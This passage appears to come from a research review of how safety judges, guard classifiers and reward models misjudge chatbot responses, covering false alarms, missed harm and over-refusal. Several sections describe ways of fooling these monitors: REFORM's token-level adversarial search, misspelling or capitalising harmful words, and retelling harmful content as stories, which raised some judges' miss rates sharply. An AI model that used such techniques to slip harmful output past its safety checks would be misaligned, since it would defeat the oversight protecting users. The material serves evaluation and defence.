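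Researchers also disagree about whether flagging a failed attempt to help with a crime is a false alarm. StrongREJECT treats it as one because the answer doesn't help the attacker, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts the answer as harmful because the model complied. StrongREJECT's standard suits someone estimating how much damage misuse could do. A developer checking whether safety training worked is better served by the other standard, and may worry that a more capable model would give correct instructions.

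Later work mostly supports the 2024 argument. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that widely used grading methods based on GPT-4 overstate attack success by 27% on average compared with manual analysis. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the graders used the same language model, so differences among those five came mainly from the grading method. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each, performed best. StrongREJECT came second on both sets.

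Mu's second set directly tests for confusion between compliance and harm because it contains no explicit refusals. Humans labeled only 73 of its 330 responses as successful attacks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Mu reports.

| Grader | False alarms (of 257 failed attacks) | Misses (of 73 successful attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 (3.9%) | 6 (8.2%) |
| StrongREJECT | 15 (5.8%) | 8 (11.0%) |
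| JailbreakBench | 30 (11.7%) | 18 (24.7%) |

JailbreakBench grades each response with one overall verdict, and more than a third of the responses it flagged were failed attacks. The more structured methods cut false alarms by half or more without missing more harm. This supports the view that many false alarms came from a crude definition of success, which better instructions can fix.

The table gives less support to the view that false alarms are the main error. All three graders made more false alarms than misses only because the set has so many failed attacks. Each grader's miss rate on harmful responses was about twice its false alarm rate on harmless ones. On Mu's other set, where successful and failed attacks were about equally common, JADES made 11 false alarms and 20 misses.

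### Cases that are hard to call

The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on how difficult the responses are. Jev's confident errors on WildGuardTest were all misses, but the balance can be very different among its uncertain cases, which operators send to another judge. Lee and colleagues had people label 40 responses on which Jev was uncertain, taken from late in the training of two Llama models. In the final labels, 31 were harmless and 9 were harmful.

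GPT-4o-mini flagged 18 of the 31 harmless responses as harmful (58.1%), while a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 8 (25.8%). The newer model also caught more of the 9 harmful responses, 8 compared with GPT-4o-mini's 7. Both judges therefore made more false alarms than misses on these cases. An operator who used GPT-4o-mini as the second judge would have blocked 18 harmless responses to stop 7 harmful ones.

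With only 31 harmless responses, the true rates could be quite different. The 95% interval is about 41% to 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 14% to 43% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The labels are also uncertain. Across the audit's 200 responses, the two annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement). At least one of them considered 12 of the 40 uncertain responses harmful, so some of the "false alarms" may be cases where reasonable people disagree.

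*AICompanionBench* has a larger sample of harmless material, with 465 conversations between people and AI companions labelled "no harm". The share of these that judges put in a harmful category ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3, with a median of 26% across the 20 models. GPT-5.4 was at the median, and Claude Opus 4.6 was at 23%. In one example, the user and the companion were acting out a scene in which a man drags someone away, and some judges labelled it physical aggression.

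The selection of these conversations inflates the rates. The researchers started from nearly 44,000 snippets and kept only those that at least four of six screening models had called unsafe, so several models had already misjudged each harmless conversation in the test. On a random sample of companion chats, the same judges would presumably raise far fewer alarms. But all 20 judges saw the same conversations and instructions, so the wide range in their rates still shows that how harsh a judge is on ambiguous material depends heavily on which model an operator picks.

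### False alarms and over-refusal

A false alarm occurs when a scorer wrongly flags a response that the chatbot has already written, whereas over-refusal is the chatbot's tendency to decline harmless requests. Users may be unable to tell them apart, since a guard that blocks a good answer and a chatbot that refuses can produce the same message. Changing the guard's cut-off could fix false alarms straight away, while fixing over-refusal may require retraining the chatbot.

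*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often guard classifiers flag safe responses to risky Chinese-language requests. The paper warns that this rate does not measure over-refusal, because many of the safe responses are themselves refusals and the test has no set of ordinary harmless requests.

A harsh scorer could cause over-refusal during training, and some reward models score refusals above helpful answers to alarming-sounding questions. But over-refusal can also develop when the scores are accurate. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a model with a safety reward equal to 1 minus the harm score of its answer. A bare refusal contains no harm, so it correctly gets almost the full reward. If training rewards nothing else, a policy that refuses every request does as well as one that refuses only harmful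 ones. To prevent this, Kim and Kumar included harmless prompts and rewarded helpful answers to them.

Kim and Kumar also blame the way models reason. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models rarely explored a harmful reading of the prompt in their reasoning, and when they did, their final answers tended to become more harmful as well. Kim and Kumar argue that such reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made and does little to work out what an ambiguous request means. They reduced over-refusal by rewarding the reasoning and the final answer separately. They used an existing moderation service as the safety scorer and did not need to make it more accurate.

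Comparisons between finished models also show no simple link with harshness. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on harmless and harmful prompts. If the models differed mainly in how harsh their training scorers had been, those that refused more harmless requests should also have complied with fewer harmful ones, but the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 0.8% and 0.2%. The models also differ in training data and many other respects, and the study didn't examine their reward models, so a harsh scorer could still explain some of the refusals.

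A convincing link would require training copies of one policy with two scorers that catch equal amounts of harm but raise different numbers of false alarms, then comparing how often the copies refuse harmless requests. Researchers would also need to check that the extra refusals fell on the kinds of request where the scorer with more false alarms had marked down good answers. The closest evidence so far is from Lee and colleagues, whose policies refused more in some but not all runs when GPT-4o-mini judged the uncertain cases.

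Over-refusal would be easier to measure than harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas used two LLM judges, whose estimates of how often each model over-refused correlated at 0.99, compared with only 0.36 for harmful compliance. The judges' estimates of Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on one benchmark were 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference that they attribute mostly to borderline responses, such as those with partial disclaimers.

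### Attacked models and ordinary use

Those who think missed harm is the larger problem can reply that attacked models don't write like ordinary chatbots. Automated attacks can produce garbled text, half-refusals and off-topic answers, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the judges' failures to such changes. It also found the responses of its smaller models somewhat harder to judge than those of its larger ones. An ordinary user typically sends a question once and reads one answer, so nobody is searching thousands of responses for one that triggers an alarm. The rates from these tests may therefore not apply to a filter on a consumer chatbot or a reward model scoring everyday answers.

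The way the study chose its responses may matter more than the attacks. One judge had already mislabeled every harmless response as harmful, and most of the plain refusals, which are easy for judges to classify, were gone. The study also could not count harmful responses that the StrongREJECT judge had missed. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% to 58% of responses in the examples above, but on 88% of the 400 responses in Mu's first set. Those responses also came from attacks, but they had not been filtered by a judge.

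Yang and colleagues, who used no such filter, tested seven guard classifiers on about 35,000 responses to Chinese requests that they had altered in 21 ways. Six of the guards missed between 36% and 77% of the unsafe responses and flagged only 3% to 15% of the safe ones. The seventh, PolyGuard, flagged 69% of the safe responses but still missed more than half of the unsafe ones. Attacks can evidently make guards miss a lot of harm, so adversarial testing alone doesn't explain why false alarms dominate in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

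Some of the alterations hid the harmful content in acrostics or scattered pieces of text, which made it hard for any guard to find. The reference labels came mostly from a panel of language models, with human experts checking samples. On the original requests, most of the guards disagreed with the labels in less than 8% of cases. PolyGuard was the exception, disagreeing in 32% to 95% of cases depending on the subject. Only 1% to 3% of the responses to these requests were unsafe, so nearly all of PolyGuard's disagreement must have been false alarms, even without an attack.

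Smaller human checks also give mixed results. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, three LLM judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by up to twenty to one. A fourth judge consistently erred toward false alarms.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its judge against human labels on 270 responses and found 26 misses, which involved subtle harm, and 10 false alarms. The judge's precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the responses were harmful and 75 were harmless. It got about 13% of each group wrong, although the paper presents it as rarely too strict. It made more misses than false alarms only because more of the responses were harmful.

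## The view that reward models already score most harm correctly

On the main public benchmarks, leading reward models give the safe response the highest score more than 90% of the time. One could conclude from these results that reward models have largely learned to recognise harm, even though guard classifiers and LLM judges miss a lot of it. The earliest evidence for this view is a 2024 benchmark on which the best reward models did far better on safety than on any other subject.

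### Safety scores in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of responses in four domains. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked 95.7% of the safety pairs correctly, compared with 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code. Guessing would give 50%.

The benchmark also tests whether style distorts a model's rankings. Each response comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. In the hard comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style. The Skywork model ranked only about 30% of these correctly in code and mathematics and 34% in chat, usually preferring the more elaborate response. But on harmful requests, it ranked 97% correctly.

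Liu and colleagues concluded that reward models detect harmful content better than other faults. They based this on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only in the safety domain. But they noted that the two responses in a safety pair differ greatly, since one refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

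The chat pairs are much closer to subtle harm. In one, the correct answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement". One reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. A one-word error in a drug's name could be just as hard to spot and could injure someone, but the safety domain has no such pairs.

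The safety score averages two accuracies, which the paper's appendix reports separately. One covers 284 harmful requests, where the reward model should prefer a refusal. The other covers 157 requests that only sound alarming, such as how to bomb an enemy base in a video game, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 93.1% |
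| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 88.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, tuned on Chatbot Arena votes | 34.5% | 90.0% |

The best model preferred a harmful answer for 1.7% of the harmful requests and a needless refusal for 6.9% of the harmless ones. Of the 20 best models overall, 17 did better on the harmful requests. Most leading reward models of 2024 therefore erred more often by preferring needless refusals than by preferring harmful answers. The model in the last row is an exception. It was tuned on votes from a public website where people compare chatbots, and it preferred the harmful answer about two-thirds of the time.

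Another weakness of the harmful-request pairs is that GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an "uncensored" Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model may be able to pick the refusal by recognising GPT-4o's style. Liu and colleagues had criticised earlier benchmarks for allowing this shortcut by pairing a strong model's response with a weaker model's.

Newer reward models have largely closed the gap between safety and the other domains. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists two later Skywork models that average 92.8% and 96.0% on RM-Bench. The second model got 93.5% of the hard comparisons right and, if the four domains still count equally, can't have scored below 84% in any of them. These results support the optimistic view better than the original safety scores did, because recognising subtle harm often means finding a small error in an otherwise good answer.

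### RewardBench 2's safety items

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than its predecessor, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it overall. But the safety subset remains easy for them. All 21 models in the paper's main table score at least 88% on its 450 items. The best safety score is 96.9%, compared with 66.3% for following precise instructions.

The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 96.7% on safety. Each item involves three comparisons, so if the model's errors were independent, it would get about 98.9% of individual comparisons right (0.989³ ≈ 0.967).

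The same model still scored higher than the other conventional reward models in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). Other kinds of scorer can do much worse on safety. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 72.4% for an LLM judge that works from written criteria, and attributes the Skywork model's lead to training on a dedicated set of safety preferences. Malik and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained reward models. Using Skywork's preference data instead of another popular mix raised safety scores by 5 to 9 points, depending on the starting model. High scores on this subset therefore depend on the particular reward model and its training data, and don't extend to LLM judges in general.

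The design of the safety items limits what even these scores can show. According to Malik and colleagues, every item has one noncompliant response and three compliant ones. In the example in their appendix, a user wants a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct response declines and warns of infection and scarring, while the three rejected responses give instructions. A model that always preferred refusals would get this item right and could get nearly all the others right too. Some of the correct responses refuse only part of a request, but they are still the least compliant of the four.

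The requests come from CoCoNot, a published collection of prompts that a chatbot should not simply comply with. Most recent models already handled them correctly, so the researchers struggled to collect bad responses. They added models with weak safety training and used instructions to make better-behaved models comply. For requests for private information, such as Bill Gates's home address, they told the model to make something up. An invented address counts as a bad response because the model complied, even though the address reveals nothing.

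The labels seem fairly reliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged only six safety items as doubtful, fewer than in any other subset. One is a request for a *Game of Thrones* episode script. The response labeled correct refuses on copyright grounds, and one of the rejected responses is a short piece of fan fiction. A model that scores 96.7% gets only about 15 items wrong, so a few bad labels could change the order of the top models but not the general result.

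### Judging the request instead of the response

A reward model could do well on both benchmarks without assessing how harmful any response is. It could classify the request as harmful or harmless, then score refusals higher for harmful requests and helpful answers higher for harmless ones. The table compares this rule with one that always scores refusals higher. The last row covers pairs in which one response gives sound advice and the other gives harmful advice. Neither response refuses, so both rules do no better than chance.

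| Test | Better response | Worse response | Always prefer refusal | Judge only the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, harmful requests | Refusal | Harmful answer | 100% | 100% |
| RM-Bench, harmless requests | Helpful answer | Needless refusal | 0% | 100% |
| RewardBench 2 safety | Full or partial refusal | Three compliant answers | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Advice pairs | Sound advice | Harmful advice | 50% | 50% |

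The 2024 Skywork model did not always prefer refusals, since it got 93% of the harmless requests right. But its benchmark results can't show whether it judged only the request or really understood harm.

A test in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer by measuring whether a model can rank responses by how severely they violate a policy. The paper's own reward model performed best by a wide margin. But the same procedure generated its training pairs and many of the test pairs, and the paper doesn't claim that the skill carries over to pairs made in other ways.

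Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that refusal tests cover the most important cases. If most harmful responses are answers to plainly harmful requests, a reward model that reliably prefers refusals there does score most harm correctly. This argument is reasonable for requests about weapons or crime, but it fails when a parent asks about a sick child, because the request is innocent and a refusal would be a poor answer. None of these benchmarks measures how much of the harm chatbots cause comes from each kind of request.

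### Plausible advice that is harmful

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the sound answer higher in all 799 advice pairs from Puri and Prakash, which is the best evidence that reward models can detect subtle harm. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from the same series, also scored the sound answer higher in every pair, by an average of 21 points. If the pairs were a random sample of all such advice, a model with no errors in 799 pairs would have a true error rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

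The design rules out several easy explanations for a model's success. Users state no plan or belief when they ask for advice, so a model can't succeed by penalising flattery alone. About half the harmful answers recommend something dangerous and the other half discourage something necessary, so always preferring caution wouldn't work either. The sound answers send the user to a doctor only where a direct answer would be unsafe. Puri and Prakash also had the two answers written separately to avoid an obvious contrast in style.

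The harmful answers also read naturally. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language model underlying one of the reward models, assigned the harmful answer a higher per-word probability than the sound one in 24.8% of the pairs. Probability does not measure quality, but the comparison suggests that that reward model learned to separate good advice from bad during its own training.

These results may also apply to filtering, where a response has to pass a fixed cut-off. The angles and vector lengths that Puri and Prakash report imply average scores of about +30 for sound advice and −7 for harmful advice for the Llama-based model, and about +18 and −3 for the Qwen-based model. A cut-off between the averages would probably catch much of the harmful advice. How much it would catch, and how much sound advice it would block, depends on how much the individual scores overlap, which the paper doesn't report.

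On the 800 further pairs about open-ended questions, such as what the model would do with one wish, the Qwen-based reward model did almost as well as the Llama-based one. It preferred the harmful answer in 1.1% of pairs, compared with 0.5% for the Llama-based one. All the errors were on either the wish question or a question about the model's philosophical thoughts.

### What the synthetic pairs leave out

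Language models wrote all the pairs, following instructions. Puri and Prakash publish the instructions for the harmful medical answers used in training, and say that the test pairs came from the same prompt-construction process. The instructions call for "plainly bad advice, not an expert-only technicality", with an error that would be obvious to anyone who knows the topic.

Such advice sounds sensible, but its errors are not subtle. In a financial example, a 27-year-old has $11,000 of credit card debt at 22% interest and a new employer that will match pension contributions. The harmful answer recommends ignoring the pension until the debt is gone, because the interest supposedly costs more in a month than the match brings in a year. Simple arithmetic is enough to find the error, since the interest is about $200 a month and the match is worth several thousand dollars a year.

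The 799 pairs show that two reward models can recognise clear errors in calm, fluent advice, but they don't test errors that only a specialist would notice. A chatbot's real mistakes may be harder to find. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, LLM judges did little better than chance at finding the potentially harmful omissions that clinicians had identified in health answers. Nobody has shown that the Skywork models would do better on those answers.

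Reward models also seem to detect deliberate errors more easily than natural ones. For the factuality subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected some wrong answers that models had produced naturally and others from models told to insert subtle errors. The subset was hardest for reward models when all the wrong answers were natural. Instructions to insert errors may leave traces in the writing that reward models can detect. If the same applies to advice, a perfect score on the 799 pairs overstates how well a reward model would do on a chatbot's accidental bad advice.

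The harmful and sound answers are almost equal in length, but the harmful ones in the test average 3.4 hedging words and the sound ones 2.6. This probably made little difference, since the original Llama-based model's preferences were almost unrelated to hedging (a correlation of 0.07). A more important limit is that both models come from Skywork, which trained them on 26 million selected preference pairs. Reward models from other developers might not do as well.

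### Passing the benchmark while preferring harm

Puri and Prakash tested whether reward models are prone to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples causes much wider misbehaviour. Besides the copy trained on mislabelled medical advice, described earlier, they trained one on mislabelled financial advice, and they repeated both experiments with the Qwen-based model. The results also show whether the benchmark's safety score can detect a reward model that prefers harmful advice.

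| Reward model and training topic | Harmful advice preferred, before → after | RewardBench 2 safety, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, medical | 0% → 87.6% | 96.3% → 85.3% |
| Llama-based, financial | 0% → 97.6% | 96.3% → 89.8% |
| Qwen-based, medical | 0% → 91.5% | 94.0% → 81.8% |
| Qwen-based, financial | 0% → 95.7% | 94.0% → 82.2% |

(For the Llama-based model with financial training, the paper gives 97.6% in one table and 95.5% in another.)

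All four corrupted copies preferred the harmful advice almost every time, yet their safety scores fell by only 7 to 12 points. Some ordinary reward models score lower than these copies, including four of the five small models that Malik and colleagues trained on the Tulu preference mix, which scored between 78% and 82%. The corrupted Llama-based copies also had higher overall scores than the uncorrupted Qwen-based model.

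The model was right on 85.3% of RewardBench 2 items but only 12.4% of the advice pairs, and the difference in format doesn't explain this gap. RewardBench 2 is the harder format because the model must score the correct response above three rejected ones, while each advice pair has only one. A model that does this on 85.3% of items must also be right in at least 85.3% of the individual comparisons.

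A likelier explanation is that the two tests depend on different preferences. The training pairs contained no refusals, so they would have done little to change how the copies ranked a refusal against a harmful answer, which is the comparison in every RewardBench 2 safety item. The copies could keep that preference while reversing their preference between sound and harmful advice. To check this, researchers would need to test the copies on dangerous requests where all the responses comply but some do more harm than others.

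Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the copies also still preferred the sound answer to many of the open-ended questions. The sound answers to these questions were slightly longer on average than the harmful ones, so most of them can't have been curt refusals. The Llama-based copies preferred the harmful answer in 17% of these pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. The Qwen-based copies did so in 24% and 51%, respectively.

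How often the copies preferred the harmful answer depended heavily on the type of question. They did so in 69% to 100% of pairs for a question from someone who has had enough of their husband, but in no more than 13% for one about historical figures. The first question asks for advice, as all the training examples did. Puri and Prakash suggest that the copies learned something narrower than a general preference for harm, and the pattern across questions supports this. The pattern also means that a good score on one kind of harm is weak evidence about another.

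Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the spread of the scores, because RewardBench 2 counts only which response scores highest. All of the retraining, including the harmless kind that favoured politeness, narrowed the range of the Llama-based model's scores on the benchmark by a factor of three to six. On the safety items, the range shrank about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much after harmful training as after politeness training. Someone with access to the original model could notice this narrowing.

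### How further training erodes the distinction

The way the preference reversed suggests that correct rankings can be fragile. A reward model represents each response as a vector, and the score depends mainly on the angle between this vector and a fixed direction, with angles below 90° giving positive scores. In the original Llama-based model, the angle averaged 78° for sound advice and 93° for harmful advice, a gap of about 15°.

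Training on politeness reduced this gap to 1.2°, with sound advice still ahead. Training on harmful advice shrank the gap and then reversed it, putting harmful advice ahead by 1.0° to 1.4°. After 10 of the 63 steps of harmful training, the gap had shrunk by about 70%, but the copies still preferred the sound answer in at least 92% of pairs. A test of rankings at that stage would have shown only a modest decline, although the copies had lost most of their ability to tell good advice from bad.

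Even harmless training can make a reward model prefer harmful advice. The politeness training described earlier changed only a small set of added weights, and it led to a preference for harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs. When Puri and Prakash let the same training change all the Llama-based model's weights, the figure rose to 19.4%, and to 40% for medical advice. Politeness may not be the only cause, because the politer training answers were also longer, vaguer and more hedged. The copy trained with added weights came to favour hedging, and the harmful test answers contain more of it.

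*VERA* (2026) reports a much larger loss for LLM judges on RewardBench 2 itself. After further training on general comparisons of chatbot answers, with no specific safety goal, safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and from 81.1% to 57.3% for one with 14 billion. Scores on the other five subsets rose. Developers who adapt a high-scoring reward model or judge to their own purposes therefore can't assume its safety score still applies.

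## Whether deliberate searches find harmful responses that score well

A fixed benchmark can only detect mistakes that its own items trigger. Leading reward models fail very few safety items on RewardBench 2, but so did the copies that Puri and Prakash deliberately trained to prefer harmful advice. Misses may therefore look rare because the standard benchmarks don't test for them. Several research groups have searched for these misses deliberately.

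Red-teaming usually targets the policy, and the searcher looks for a harmful answer. When the target is a reward model, the searcher looks for two responses to the same prompt where the worse one gets the higher score. The searcher must know which response is worse, which is hard because the reward model's own scores can't be used to decide this, and people can't check every pair in a search that produces thousands.

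### How REFORM searches

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model under test to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, starts with a pair of responses that people have already ranked, then looks for a new version of one that people would rank the same way but that the reward model scores wrongly.

To find bad responses that score too high, they first train a language model on the preference data with the labels swapped, so that it writes the kind of response people rejected. At each step, this model proposes its five most likely next tokens. The search adds each one to the text so far, scores the result with the reward model, and keeps the token *t* with the highest value of

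$$r(x, y_{<i}, t) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here *y*₍<*i*₎ is the text so far, π⁻ is the probability the swapped-label model gives the token, and α sets how much fluency counts relative to the score. The finished response shows a failure of the reward model if it outscores the response people preferred.

A reversed search looks for good responses that score too low. A model trained on the correct labels proposes tokens, and the search keeps those that lower the reward model's score. The result counts as a failure if it scores below the response that people rejected.

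The method has two weak points. The reward model learned to score complete responses, but the search uses it to score fragments, which Pathmanathan and Huang accept as an imperfect shortcut. Also, a response built from the proposals of a "bad" model may not be bad, so they had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate whether the new versions were about as harmful as the originals.

### What REFORM found

Pathmanathan and Huang trained reward models on two sets of human comparisons that cover harmlessness, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (42,537 pairs) and BeaverTails (75,077 pairs). They started their searches from 512 test pairs in each set. They report success rates in the two directions only in charts without printed values, so the comparison relies on their description.

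REFORM and two simpler methods, random edits and asking a language model to change a named quality such as clarity, all found bad responses that scored too high. REFORM did not find them for every prompt. Letting it choose from ten or more tokens found more but made the text less readable. Only REFORM found good responses that scored too low.

These reward models were weak, so the success of random edits in making bad responses score too well is limited evidence that missed harm is the easier mistake to provoke. On unaltered test pairs, the models ranked only 63.3% (Helpful–Harmless) and 68.8% (BeaverTails) correctly. The success rate is the share of all test pairs in which the new version is ranked wrongly against the other response, so returning the original text unchanged would have succeeded on 37% and 31% of them.

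The two directions also don't correspond to missed harms and false alarms. In one example, a user asks for help with stealing personal data, and both of the original responses comply, scoring 3.4 and 2.8. The search found a misspelled version of the rejected one that scored 6.0. That score is a mistake, but all three responses are harmful and a filter should have blocked them. In another example, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2, while two responses that complied scored 3.3 and 2.1. The paper counts this as a good response that scored too low, but a system that picks the highest-scoring response would have delivered a harmful one.

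REFORM then uses the failures as training data. Pathmanathan and Huang started their search from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest reward-model loss, which earlier work suggested influence training most. They added the versions that fooled the model to the original data, with the correct ranking, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Including the original data was essential, because when they instead continued training the old model on the failures alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

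To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model pad responses with needless words, or capitalise, repeat or misspell the harmful words in them. One answer's score fell from 4.6 to −15.4 when it became long-winded. In the version of their paper published in July 2026, they report that retraining improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average, although it didn't help with capitalisation.

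This improvement is mostly evidence of fewer false alarms. The test's formula alters only the better response in each pair, so it measures whether good answers keep their rank and provides little evidence on whether the new model catches more harm. The printed examples are consistent with this. After retraining, the score for a factual answer about what crack cocaine is rose from −19.6 to 6.1. The score for a response that explained how to rob a gas station also rose, from −13.4 to −4.8, though it stayed negative.

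In an earlier workshop version, Pathmanathan and Huang added a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 14B. Without any instruction to try other languages, REFORM exploited a weakness with multilingual text in this model that it had not exploited in the Mistral-based one. A standard test could easily overlook this weakness.

### A search against a stronger reward model

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attacked a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that does well on RewardBench 2, making it a harder target than reward models that get a third of ordinary pairs wrong. A version of Qwen3-8B, altered so that it no longer refuses, wrote harmful requests that looked like legitimate work, along with a harmful and a safe response to each. The reward model scored both responses. A small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, also answered each request, and an LLM judge graded its answer for harm.

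An attempt succeeded if the reward model overrated a harmful response that the policy would not have written, if the policy gave a harmful answer that the reward model scored low, or if both failed at once. The search produced 4,000 samples and exposed a failure in 63.5% of cases. After Liang and colleagues retrained the reward model on the failures and then retrained the policy against it, a second search succeeded 4.3% of the time.

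So a strong public reward model does overrate some harmful responses, but the 63.5% figure can't be read as its miss rate because it includes cases where only the policy failed. The policy was weak. Before the repair, the judge rated just 28% of the policy's answers to one set of red-teaming prompts as completely safe. The search was also designed to reuse themes and disguises more often after they worked, which raises the success rate.

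The 4.3% has the opposite problem, because the second search used the same kinds of request that the repair had covered. Liang and colleagues say their method may miss rare cases and long conversations, and that it isn't designed for some specialised attacks. They describe the remaining failures as mostly ambiguous and expect removing them would make the policy refuse too much.

Needless refusals on a set of harmless prompts rose from 7% to 10% after the repair. The figure was 19% when the training left out examples meant to discourage over-refusal. Fixing misses without also training on harmless requests that sound alarming can evidently lead to more needless refusals.

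### Confidence under realistic changes

Both of these searches look for the worst case. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the effect of changes to text that nobody intends as an attack. It applies ten kinds of change to benchmark items. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors, odd spacing or a stray web link. The other five alter the responses, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding length or translating them.

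The model's confidence here is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response in a pair wins. If the better response leads by 3 points before the change and by 1 point after, confidence falls from 95% to 73%. The ranking is still right, so accuracy doesn't change.

Let Δ be the fall in confidence for one pair. Over *N* pairs, the test computes

$$t = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta)}{\text{sd}(\Delta)/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta)}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}$$

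where *d* measures the size of the effect. If the change had no systematic influence, confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall, so the plus and minus signs of the Δ values would be arbitrary. The program therefore flips the signs at random many times and recalculates *t* each time. The *p*-value is (*c* + 1)/(*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of reshuffles and *c* is how many of them gave a *t* at least as large as the real one. With 999 reshuffles and none that large, *p* is 0.001. Because every model faces ten such tests, Zang and colleagues also adjust the thresholds to limit the share of false discoveries.

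Tests of 26 reward models on RM-Bench found that systematic falls in confidence were common in the safety domain and much rarer in mathematics and code. More models showed these falls on the safety items of RewardBench 2 than on those of RM-Bench, and the falls were larger. Nearly every model was rated high-risk on safety. Models that lost confidence when prompts changed usually also lost it when responses changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on harmful requests and 0.65 on harmless ones that sound alarming.

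This counts against the view that reward models have largely solved safety, but it doesn't favour either kind of error. Lost confidence moves a model towards preferring the harmful answer on a harmful request and a needless refusal on a harmless one, and Zang and colleagues found both.

A model can also lose confidence without missing a harm. On harmful requests, the test's results were only loosely related to changes in accuracy, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.45 depending on the kind of change. A tiny fall in confidence can produce a large *d* if it is nearly the same for every pair. The logistic function also flattens out, so a model with very wide score gaps can lose much of that gap without the test detecting it. If the Skywork model's average lead of 37 points on the advice pairs halved, its confidence would still be almost exactly 100%.

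Zang and colleagues argue that confidence matters more than accuracy in practice. With each of ten of the reward models, they trained one policy on clean text and another on altered text. The more confidence a reward model lost, the worse the policy trained on altered text did relative to the other (a rank correlation of −0.88), while the change in accuracy predicted little. But they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and they tested general chat rather than safety.

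### Harm retold as a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) counted errors directly in *Know Thy Judge*, but they tested safety judges rather than reward models. They gave four judges 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, labelled by majority vote among three people. A language model then rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. People labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful.

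| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, as a story | False alarms, original | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

In the original wording, three of the four judges raised more false alarms than they missed harms, but when the same content was told as stories, the reverse was true of three of the four. Llama-Guard-3 instead became stricter with stories. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24% but hardly affected the other judges' misses, and bullet points made little difference for any judge. When Eiras and colleagues deliberately altered responses to deceive the judges, misses rose much further, and one judge passed every harmful response.

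Each group has 50 responses, so a single response changes the rate by 2 percentage points. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which is weak evidence of a real increase. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Of the studies here, this one most clearly supports the idea that fixed tests understate how much harm judges miss. Nobody chose the story style because it fooled a particular judge, yet a judge that missed 12% of the harm on the standard test missed three times as much after a change that people barely noticed. Eiras and colleagues also suspect that some of the judges had trained on data like the test set, so the miss rates for the original wording may be too low.

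### Existence and frequency

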